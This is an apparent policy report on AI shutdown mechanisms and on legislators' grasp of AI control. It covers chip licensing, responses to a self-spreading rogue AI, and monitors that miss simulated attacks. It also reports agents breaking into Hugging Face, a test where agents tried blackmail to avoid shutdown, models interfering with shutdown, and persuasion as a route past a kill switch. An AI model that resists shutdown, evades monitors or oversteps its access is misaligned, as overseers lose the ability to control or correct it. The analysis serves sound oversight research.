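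A thousand copies, however, need 16,000 chips, which cost $768,000 a day to rent and draw roughly 20 megawatts, as much power as a small town uses. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and electricity companies could all notice a customer of that size. Theft is therefore hard to reverse, but the authorities have a reasonable chance of preventing the thief from using the model on a large scale. A thief who already owns a data centre, such as a hostile government, avoids most of these checks.

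RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for model weights and better tracking of computing resources. It warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

### Chips that stop without permission

Hardware controls might let a government stop a stolen model without finding the thief. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular message from the authorities. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, or the system would not operate.

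Nitzberg's chip stops when it receives no signal, so it doesn't need an order to stop. This matters because, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location is unknown, especially if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. A chip that needs permission to continue will stop in that situation by itself.

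Petrie proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every chip. Each block works in the same way:

1. It generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes the number to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
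4. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as routing data, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

An old licence won't work because it doesn't match the new random number. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

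A licence's length involves a trade-off. If chips need a message every minute, as Nitzberg suggests, the authorities can stop them almost at once, but a short network failure also stops every hospital system that runs on them. Petrie would make licences last for days to give operators time to restore a broken connection, but a thief could then keep using the chips for days after the authorities stopped issuing licences.

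This is a design for future chips, and the millions already in use don't have the blocks. Manufacturers might be able to add licences to some current chips through a software update, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this is "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" unless inspectors also use measures such as security cameras. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for AI development, and likewise finds that protection built into the hardware would be more robust but slower to introduce.

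A licence also applies to a chip, whatever model it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a fixed amount of calculation, after which the chip stops or slows down. Such licences suit a government that wants to halt a large training run or disable smuggled chips. To stop one dangerous model in a busy commercial data centre, the government would also have to stop the harmless models on the same chips.

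### Openly published weights

A site that hosts an open-weight model can remove it within minutes, and a cloud company can refuse to run it. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded. Each owner can switch off their own copy, but no one can make all the owners do so, and some will have altered theirs. Somani and colleagues point out that unmonitored access and modification also make problems in these models harder to detect.

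The number of chips a model needs still limits what people can do with it. A government could forbid cloud companies to run particular models, which would prevent most customers from using the largest ones. The ban wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on an ordinary computer. For open-weight models, most of the useful decisions therefore come before publication, when the developer has the only copy.

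### A system that has spread by itself

The hardest case is an AI system that copies itself onto machines around the world against its developer's wishes. Nobody has reported a system doing this outside a test. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States could respond alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

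The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centre walls would weaken the pulse, and the machines inside might survive while the public electricity supply failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

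Shutting down the internet would take one of three forms, and each has a serious gap:

- The United States could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in American territory. Most name searches would fail after about a day, but an AI system could store the numerical addresses and do without names.
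- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- People could disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are over 1,000 such places, as well as satellites and private cables.

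All three would hinder the system without removing it. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet, while banks, emergency services and factories struggled to operate.

The third option is to use other AI programs. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But no one has built them, and a program independent enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control.

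Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his paper doesn't show that a spreading system is unstoppable. He concludes that countries would need to coordinate many local responses and plan them before the crisis. Above all, he wants to prevent such a system from arising.

Gruetzemacher (2026), who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, develops the planning further in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He identifies five things an AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Responders would contain the system by cutting it off from these, then eliminate what remained before restoring anything. If they restored power too soon, a dormant copy on a forgotten device could restart the crisis. In the worst cases, he would accept catastrophic damage from shutting down power and industry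 if the alternative was human extinction.

The power cuts in such a plan could kill many people by themselves. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies beforehand, which would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to act. Most of these preparations would be useful in a war, a storm or an ordinary cyber-attack, even if no AI system ever escapes.

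### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton thinks a kill switch will fail in the long run for another reason: a superintelligent system could persuade people not to use the switch. He made the prediction to CNN in September 2026, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His reason appears in a Ukrainian report on the interview, ZN.UA's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*.

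A year earlier, Hinton had argued more broadly against companies' plans to keep smarter systems submissive. Egan quotes him in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*: "They're going to have all sorts of ways to get around that." Putting an off switch on separate equipment may keep an AI system's software from reaching it, but a person still has to use the switch, and that person can be deceived, bribed or persuaded.

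Nitzberg's chips change this problem without solving it. A system trying to keep running would have to talk someone into sending the next licence, instead of talking someone out of pressing a button. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a key, so the system would have to persuade all of them. That is harder, but Hinton could reply that the parties would have an ordinary reason to approve, since refusing would shut down services people need.

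Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome, such as strong cryptography and power switches that only a person can operate. He draws on RAND work on how to limit such a system to methods of attack that often fail or attract attention, and gives persuading people as an example. Hinton expects AI systems to become very good at persuasion. The two disagree about how reliably trained people with strict procedures can resist a much cleverer persuader, and no experiment can yet settle that.

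Dev Nag, the founder of an AI company, says in Williams (2025), *If AI attempts to take over world*, that building shutdown mechanisms "teaches these systems how to resist them," as a virus adapts to a vaccine. That could happen if developers repeatedly rewarded a model for avoiding shutdown during training. A circuit breaker that plays no part in training would not have this effect, so the claim is a reason to train models carefully, not to avoid building shutdown mechanisms.

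Hinton's objection is about systems far more capable than any that people have stopped so far. It gives legislators little reason to reject an off switch for today's models, but strong reason not to treat one as permission to build superintelligence. Hinton supports letting independent experts check companies' models, which could reveal a dangerous ability early enough for people to respond.

### What stopping costs, and who pays

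A hospital that checks prescriptions with a model knows that it depends on one, but other organisations may depend on a model without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into a product they use. Closing a whole data centre has wider effects. In financial markets, for example, trading, the settlement of payments and the records that regulators require may all rely on the same building, according to A-Team Insight.

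In a July 2026 analysis, RAND expects misbehaving AI to become a normal risk for companies and countries. If so, organisations should prepare to lose a model the way they prepare for a power cut. A hospital could keep a second supplier's model ready or have pharmacists rehearse checking prescriptions by hand. These preparations cost money every year, and a hospital that has never lost its model may be tempted to cut them.

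Foreign customers also worry about losing access to services. In a Proton survey that Kelly cites, 74 per cent of respondents said they had this worry, and some ranked it above ransomware. Proton benefits from the worry because it sells European alternatives to American online services, but the June order had already shown that the worry was realistic.

The company that owns the model usually has to decide whether to stop it before knowing how serious the problem is. Suppose stopping for a day would cost the company $100 million. If the problem is serious, continuing would cause $10 billion in damage, of which courts would make the company pay $1 billion. Stopping is worthwhile for society if the chance of a serious problem exceeds 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, but it is worthwhile for the company only if the chance exceeds 10 per cent. If the chance is 5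 per cent, a company that considers only its own money will keep running a model that everyone else would want it to stop.

Vermeer made the same point to Hall without the figures, saying that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. This is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the summer's incidents, and companies also care about their reputations and may fear stricter laws. But the two companies acted after the break-ins had happened, when there was no doubt that the alarm was real.

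Making companies pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap, as would letting someone else order the stop, as Lieu's bill does. But officials have the opposite incentive, because they don't pay for the lost business and may attract more blame for a disaster they failed to prevent than for an unnecessary shutdown.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

The chance that an alarm is real is hard to estimate. Anthropic tested automatic monitoring of its Claude Opus 4.6 model with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, half the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitor reliably caught only eight. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, although Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

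People may detect an attack by an AI system without knowing which system to shut down. Hugging Face knew in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose model it was, so it could not have asked OpenAI to shut it down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyber-attack by rogue AI agents. Advisers in that position might also have to recommend a response before knowing which systems to stop.

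Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. If a system is deliberately undermining human control, he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each of which someone must authorise. The distinction makes sense, but responders may not know at first which situation they are in. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so deliberately, but they were trying to pass a test.

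Automatic cut-offs also need a number that triggers them. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index, which everyone can see, falls by 7 per cent. AI has no such measure. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. Altman said in September that OpenAI is developing automatic shut-offs, according to The News International. If OpenAI published the conditions that trigger them, other companies and regulators could use those as a starting point.

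### Is a compulsory switch a security hole?

Critics also argue that a switch is itself dangerous. The strongest version of their argument assumes that many institutions will depend on a few models. An attacker who wants to disrupt thousands of hospitals today has to attack many different systems. If those hospitals come to rely on three or four models, each with one fast and well-tested switch, an attacker who gains control of a switch can disrupt them all in a minute. A law requiring the switch would also reveal its existence to every hostile government, and would bar a company from removing the switch even if the company found it could not protect it.

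The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* supports this argument with the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Every encrypted call carried a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which let officials with both halves of the key decrypt it.

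In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered that the chip checked the access field with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, and then make calls that the government could not unlock. CyberScoop writes that this flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the back door, but it did not let strangers listen in. The case is still a good warning that a compulsory mechanism can fail in ways its designers overlooked.

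CyberScoop also acknowledges that the Clipper chip put the secrecy of conversations at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. An attacker who reads a secret message does permanent damage, but if an attacker switches off a model, the company can switch it back on. In a hospital or on a power grid, the outage can still kill people before that happens.

The argument is weaker against H.R. 9917's requirements. A company that hosts a model already has most of the shutdown abilities the bill would require, because it needs them to install updates, block criminals and collect payment. An attacker with the right administrator's password could switch off such a model today. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to send an order for the company's own staff to carry out, and the government would not get a key or a connection to the company's machines.

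CyberScoop says the bill would build kill switches into the infrastructure that the economy depends on. But a water company that uses a hosted model already depends on the developer's willingness and ability to keep serving it. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could require backup systems.

The objection is still partly right, because a company might replace several scattered controls with a single central one to obey an order quickly, and that control would be a more attractive target. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no security requirements for it, and CISA's standards for shutting models down would be voluntary. Someone could also send the company a forged order. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring two people's approval for a full shutdown, separate equipment for the controls, and a way to verify orders. The rules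 would also need to let a company restart quickly after a forged order.

The objection is much stronger against switches in chips, because these would be new and someone other than the chip's owner would hold the keys. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who deleted every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and that one who stole them could issue unlimited licences, making the switch useless. He suggests storing backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

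A government could also misuse its position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) examines chips that work only if they can confirm their location by contacting a trusted landmark. Whoever runs the landmark could shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. Hiding each chip's identity and letting chips use several countries' landmarks would make this harder. A legislator could reasonably support Lieu's bill and still want much more evidence before requiring a switch in every chip, though CyberScoop treats the bill and a separate proposal on chip security as the same mistake.

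### Factory switches and product recalls

Supporters and critics of an AI off switch both compare it to familiar machines. Nitzberg uses the example of a factory's emergency stop. It works because the machines are in one place, the person at the switch can usually see the danger, and the factory's owner bears most of the cost of stopping. A model in one data centre is fairly similar, except that its users may be thousands of miles away and get no warning. The comparison doesn't hold for stolen or published weights because, unlike factory machines, they can be copied in 13 minutes.

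Lieu's bill is closer to a product recall than to the crash tests he compared it with. Recalling a hosted model is more effective than recalling a car, because the developer can withdraw it from every customer at once. A car maker has to find the owners and persuade them to bring their cars in, and some never do. A recall works far less well for open-weight models than for cars, because there is no register of owners and each owner can copy the model.

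A car recall also normally ends with the owner getting the repaired car back. Lieu's bill lets a company appeal a shutdown order, but it does not specify what the company must fix, or who must approve the fix, before the model can be switched back on.

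## How much do legislators understand about AI control?

Lieu and Sobel both described their own proposals inaccurately, but mistakes by two sponsors are weak evidence of what other members of Congress and Parliament understand. No published survey appears to have tested what legislators know about stopping an AI system. Several surveys have asked whether officials worry about AI or want to regulate it, and a few have asked whether they feel informed. Legislators' concern about AI plausibly exceeds their understanding of it, but researchers have measured only their concern.

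Testing the claim means separating legislators' concern about AI from their general knowledge of it and their knowledge of how to control it. General knowledge includes, for example, knowing that a model is a file that does nothing until someone runs it. Knowledge of control means knowing what would stop a particular system, who could do it and what would keep running afterwards. A member who uses a chatbot every day may not know that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. A former hospital manager who has lived through a computer failure may understand the harm a shutdown would cause better than a programmer does.

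### What officials say about their own knowledge

The largest survey covers local politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, 52 per cent said no and 30 per cent said yes. (The paper also gives the first figure as 54 per cent.)

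Concern rose sharply between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative went from 35 to 55 per cent, and support for government regulation went from 56 to 74 per cent. Many officials therefore wanted rules for a technology they did not feel ready to make decisions about.

That is the best evidence for a gap, but it has limits. Most of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. They also rated their own knowledge, and a cautious engineer might report feeling less informed than a confident novice. The policy in the survey closest to shutdown was regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". 72 per cent supported it, but an official could do so without knowing how to turn a system off.

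British MPs were no more confident. In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals (*MP survey 2023*, 2023). While 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, only 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. If the 108 had been a random sample of the House, the margin of error on the second figure would be about 7 percentage points. Even fewer MPs, 6 per cent, were confident in existing regulators' ability to govern AI. According to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, that share hardly differed between Conservative and Labour members. But the 2024 election replaced about half the Commons, and MPs who understand AI's implications for society may still not know where a model runs.

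Surveys of congressional staff measure their opinions on AI regulation and their political forecasts, not their knowledge of AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86 per cent of aides wanted the government, not private industry, to take the lead in regulating AI. It gives no sample size, and it reached 86 by averaging the Republican figure of 77 and the Democratic figure of 96, without accounting for how many aides from each party replied. It also gives 88 per cent for aides over 30 and 94 per cent for younger ones, so if everyone stated their age, the true total cannot be as low as 86. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that only 11 per cent of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in this Congress, compared with 43 per cent for protections for children online.

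### What the hearings show

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three themes that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

Leach argues that senators dropped the qualifications that witnesses had included. In May 2023, for example, Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". That example is convincing, but a statement from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, is weaker evidence because he spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

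The theme of inevitability has more to do with control. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". The metaphor suits open-weight models, but not a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A senator who applied it to both kinds would underestimate what a shutdown law could do. Booker may not have learned the metaphor from industry, since he used it at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third.

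Leach treats AI models as machines that copy patterns and much of the talk about their future as hype, so another researcher might sort the same statements differently. Leach also does not examine what senators said about shutdown, although Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch at the second hearing.

*Regulating AI* (2026) used a more systematic method. It compared how often reports by American state legislatures' AI committees mention particular risks with how often those risks appear in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from published research. The researchers recorded a risk only where a report explicitly called something a risk, challenge or concern. A warning that personal data might leak counted, but "data privacy is important" did not. However, they counted every mention equally, so a committee that copied the words "loss of control" from a witness's slides would score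 the same as one that spent a day on the subject.

Researchers could use *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings, to follow individual members over time. They could check whether a senator who heard Russell in July 2023 later distinguished between stopping a developer's servers and stopping every copy of a model. But staff write many of the questions that members read out, so the transcript may show what an aide knows rather than what the member knows.

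### Degrees, staff and chatbots

In his August article, Lieu called himself one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree. If he is right, that is about 0.6 per cent of the 535 voting members. Depending on how one classifies degrees, the count leaves out some relevant education. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began studying for one in machine learning in his seventies.

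A degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about AI control. Lieu earned his degree before today's language models existed, and Sobel's is in information systems. Their clearest mistakes were about the legal reach of their own proposals, which a computing course doesn't teach. Lieu's practical judgement may be better evidence of what he understands. When he had an AI agent pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, he created a new email account for it because he could not predict what it would do with his real one. Limiting an agent's access before it starts doesn't require a kill switch and is one of the most reliable forms of control.

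In the same article, Lieu quoted an agent that had deleted a software company's entire production database in April. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, and Lieu presented this as its answer. But a model's explanation after the event is also generated text, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. The company's records of the agent's commands and permissions would be better evidence and more useful to anyone writing a law.

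Most members depend on aides for this kind of detail. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff, who must cover every subject from farming to defence and also help constituents. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes him as evidence of such a gap but does not measure one. Hammond's organisation trains congressional staff, and the aides who ask him for help are probably not typical, because well-informed aides have less reason to call.

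Congressional aides may already have felt short of expert help a decade ago. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, 81 per cent of senior congressional aides said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with their access. The survey covered policy in general, so it offers evidence about the conditions in which aides learn but doesn't measure what they know about AI.

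Members and staff use AI a great deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional offices were using chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*, Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, said he uses Grok "as I use a calculator" and asks it to cite its sources. Asking for sources is a sensible precaution against wrong answers, but using a chatbot this way teaches a person almost nothing about agents, because the chatbot looks the same whether or not the company behind it can shut it down.

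Outsiders' opinions are even weaker evidence. Hale reports in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* that most British technology workers surveyed by the consultancy Teneo were not sure that MPs understand what AI does. Those workers were judging politicians mainly from a distance, and nobody had tested the workers' own understanding of AI either.

### What a proper test would ask

A useful test would ask about facts that specialists largely agree on. It would also include some questions with reassuring correct answers, so that a legislator could not score well by always choosing the most alarming answer. The following questions are a starting point.

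| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can a developer withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers from all its customers within a day? | Yes |
| If it does, can its own staff still use the model? | Yes, unless it also stops internal use |
| If a developer shuts down its servers, do downloaded copies of its open-weight models stop? | No |
| If a bank's agent has already scheduled payments in ordinary software, does stopping the model cancel them? | No |
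| In staged tests, have models ever interfered with a shutdown mechanism? | Yes |
| Does a company's ability to shut a model down prove that the model will not resist? | No |

Guessing would inflate the scores. Suppose 60 per cent of members answer a yes-or-no question correctly. If those who don't know the answer guess, half of them will be right by luck, so the share who really know, *k*, satisfies *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.6. That makes *k* 20 per cent. Offering "don't know" as an answer would help, as would asking members how sure they are, since a member who is wrong but certain probably won't call an expert before voting, as an unsure member might.

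The same members would also have to say how worried they are. Otherwise a researcher might find high concern and low scores in Congress without learning whether the most worried members are the ones with low scores. Those members might instead be the best informed, for example because concern led them to read about the subject.

Few legislators would volunteer for a test that could embarrass them, so the results would have to be anonymous. Even then, some would hand the questions to an aide. The aide's answers wouldn't measure what the legislator knows, but they might still show what the legislator's staff know.

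Campaigners use a much simpler measure. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of the group's meetings with members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures, treats a public stance as a verifiable sign that a politician understands the problem. A signature shows that a politician is willing to be associated with a statement, but a politician can sign after a persuasive meeting without understanding much, or understand the argument well and reject it.

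### Experts do not agree either

A test could not fairly ask how likely people are to lose control of AI, the question that worries legislators most. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other researchers in the survey were asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording or the choice of who answered must have affected the estimates.

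That survey is three years old and predates the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Some specialists have since become more public about their alarm. In September 2026, Axios reported that several Anthropic researchers had warned in a single week that rogue AI could destroy humanity. Thorstad, by contrast, doubts the usual arguments about shutdown. Sanders and Paul could each find a qualified person who shares their view, so neither senator's level of concern shows ignorance, although the reasons they give for it might.

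Hatz and colleagues cite a comparison in which American voters considered large-scale AI risks more likely and more serious than experts did, though both groups favoured regulation.

### Does a legislator need to know how the switch works?

Legislators often regulate machines they could not build. American safety rules specify the distance in which a car must be able to stop and leave the design of the brakes to engineers. Lieu's bill similarly requires companies to be able to stop inference but does not tell them how.

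Insisting that legislators master the technology can do harm. Leach cites the scholar Schneider's argument that industry gains undue influence when people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Companies know their own models best, so under that rule they would write the law. Technical experts also make mistakes about legislation. Fei-Fei Li, for example, largely overlooked the limit on the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 when she objected to the bill.

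But a legislator who sets a goal needs to know whether anyone can meet it. In 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft encryption bill that would have made companies hand over readable data when a court ordered them to. The draft didn't say how companies should do this. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company has no readable data to give. The Brennan Center notes that experts criticised the bill because it would in effect have banned such encryption on phones.

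The episode does not prove that the two senators misunderstood encryption, since they may have known the consequence and thought it worth accepting. Still, the draft shows what a shutdown law should avoid. A law that required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would, in effect, ban them from publishing weights, because no developer could comply after doing so. Congress might decide that it wants such a ban, but members should know before they vote that the law would have this effect.

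### The 86 per cent who want an off switch

Rep. Ted Lieu wrote in August that 86 per cent of voters support requiring companies to keep the ability to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. His office went further in the press release, saying that voters support "this exact kind" of capability. The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

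Eighty-six per cent of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. Agreement was 88 per cent among Democrats and 83 per cent among Republicans, so Lieu is right that support crosses party lines. The survey ended the day before the order that took Anthropic's models offline and six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, so voters wanted a switch before either event.

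The survey did not ask about Lieu's bill, which was not yet public. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and lists three very different kinds of control that an "off switch" could mean: restricting access to chips, disabling a model, or cutting a data centre's power. The word "guaranteed" makes agreement even easier, because the question did not mention that nobody can guarantee a switch for an open-weight model.

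The question format probably raised the figure too, because people tend to agree with a statement when an interviewer offers no alternative. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents had to choose between two policies, and the results were less lopsided. Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative included safety rules. The sample came from panels that people choose to join, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points understates the uncertainty. A majority probably does agree with the statement, but the 86 per cent figure is a poor guide to how voters would feel about a particular law.

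Later polls confirm the general mood. Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. The 86 per cent figure is easy to confuse with Lieu's.

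Legislators can find polls that support different policies for dealing with the danger. The progressive site Common Dreams reported in September that over two-thirds of voters backed Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, respondents preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Opinion may have moved over the summer, but the alternatives that pollsters offer clearly affect the answers.

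A poll would be more useful to Congress if it described the drawbacks of a shutdown switch and specified who would control it. Pollsters could ask voters whether they would accept a shutdown that also disabled their hospital's prescription checks for a day, or whether they would let a president they distrust order one.

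## Who advises legislators on AI control, and what improves their understanding?

Members of Congress can ask Congress's own researchers whether a shutdown bill would work. Two congressional agencies have published short briefings on AI agents, but neither explains how to stop one. Campaign groups and AI companies offer fuller answers, but they also have a stake in what Congress does.

### Congress's own researchers

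The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress without recommending policies. Its two-page brief *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) ends with questions for Congress, including whether to require companies to let the government test their models before release, as some now do voluntarily.

In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's product Claude Code to attack about 30 other organisations, in a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. One sentence in the brief wrongly says the group targeted the code behind Anthropic's own tools. The brief describes the attacks correctly a few lines later, and mentions that some researchers doubt how much the AI did alone, but a hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic was the victim.

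The technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Its two-page *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents warns that in one test they "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down," but doesn't mention that the humans were fictional. Sanders also left this out when he mentioned blackmail in the Senate five months later. The *Spotlight* also reports that the best agent in one study could finish only about 30 per cent of software tasks, but that figure was soon out of date. More recently, GAO has published a framework for comparing how competitive the United States and other countries are in AI, a subject that interests Congress more than shutdown does.

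Both agencies are nonpartisan, but Congress controls their budgets. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that a House Republican bill in 2025 would have cut GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, who then led the agency, warned that the loss of staff would force it to stop all technical assistance to Congress. The final budget that November left GAO's funding roughly level.

### The office Congress closed

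From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was meant to give early warning of a technology's likely benefits and harms (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). It employed nearly 150 scientists at its peak and wrote about 750 reports. Twelve legislators, six from each party, oversaw its work.

Newt Gingrich's Republican majority defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, told Duffany that the office's prominent studies of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme had also made it a target. A new office would face the same danger, because it would eventually have to tell the sponsors of a popular bill that their shutdown switch could not stop the systems that worried them.

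Supporters have tried repeatedly to bring the office back. The House approved $6 million for it in its draft 2020 budget, but the Senate removed the money. A bill to modernise the office had 51 cosponsors when first introduced, 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year, so $6 million would fund only a small start.

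The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), created by Congress, has drafted two cheaper alternatives. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years, give it $13.4 million a year and instruct it to recruit AI specialists. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser who directs members' questions to the right expert and holds monthly off-the-record briefings. In July, the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the bills.

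Speed matters more for AI than it did for missile defence. OTA's reports were usually 100 to 300 pages long, while Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models. In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Graves and Daniel Schuman compared a new OTA with a larger GAO team. They wanted any new office to work faster and to serve ordinary members as well as committee chairs. Germany's parliament kept its technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, but that would still have been too slow to help in July. An adviser who could read a draft overnight and point out that "structured testing" had no definition would have been more useful to Lieu than a long report.

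### Government testers in Washington and London

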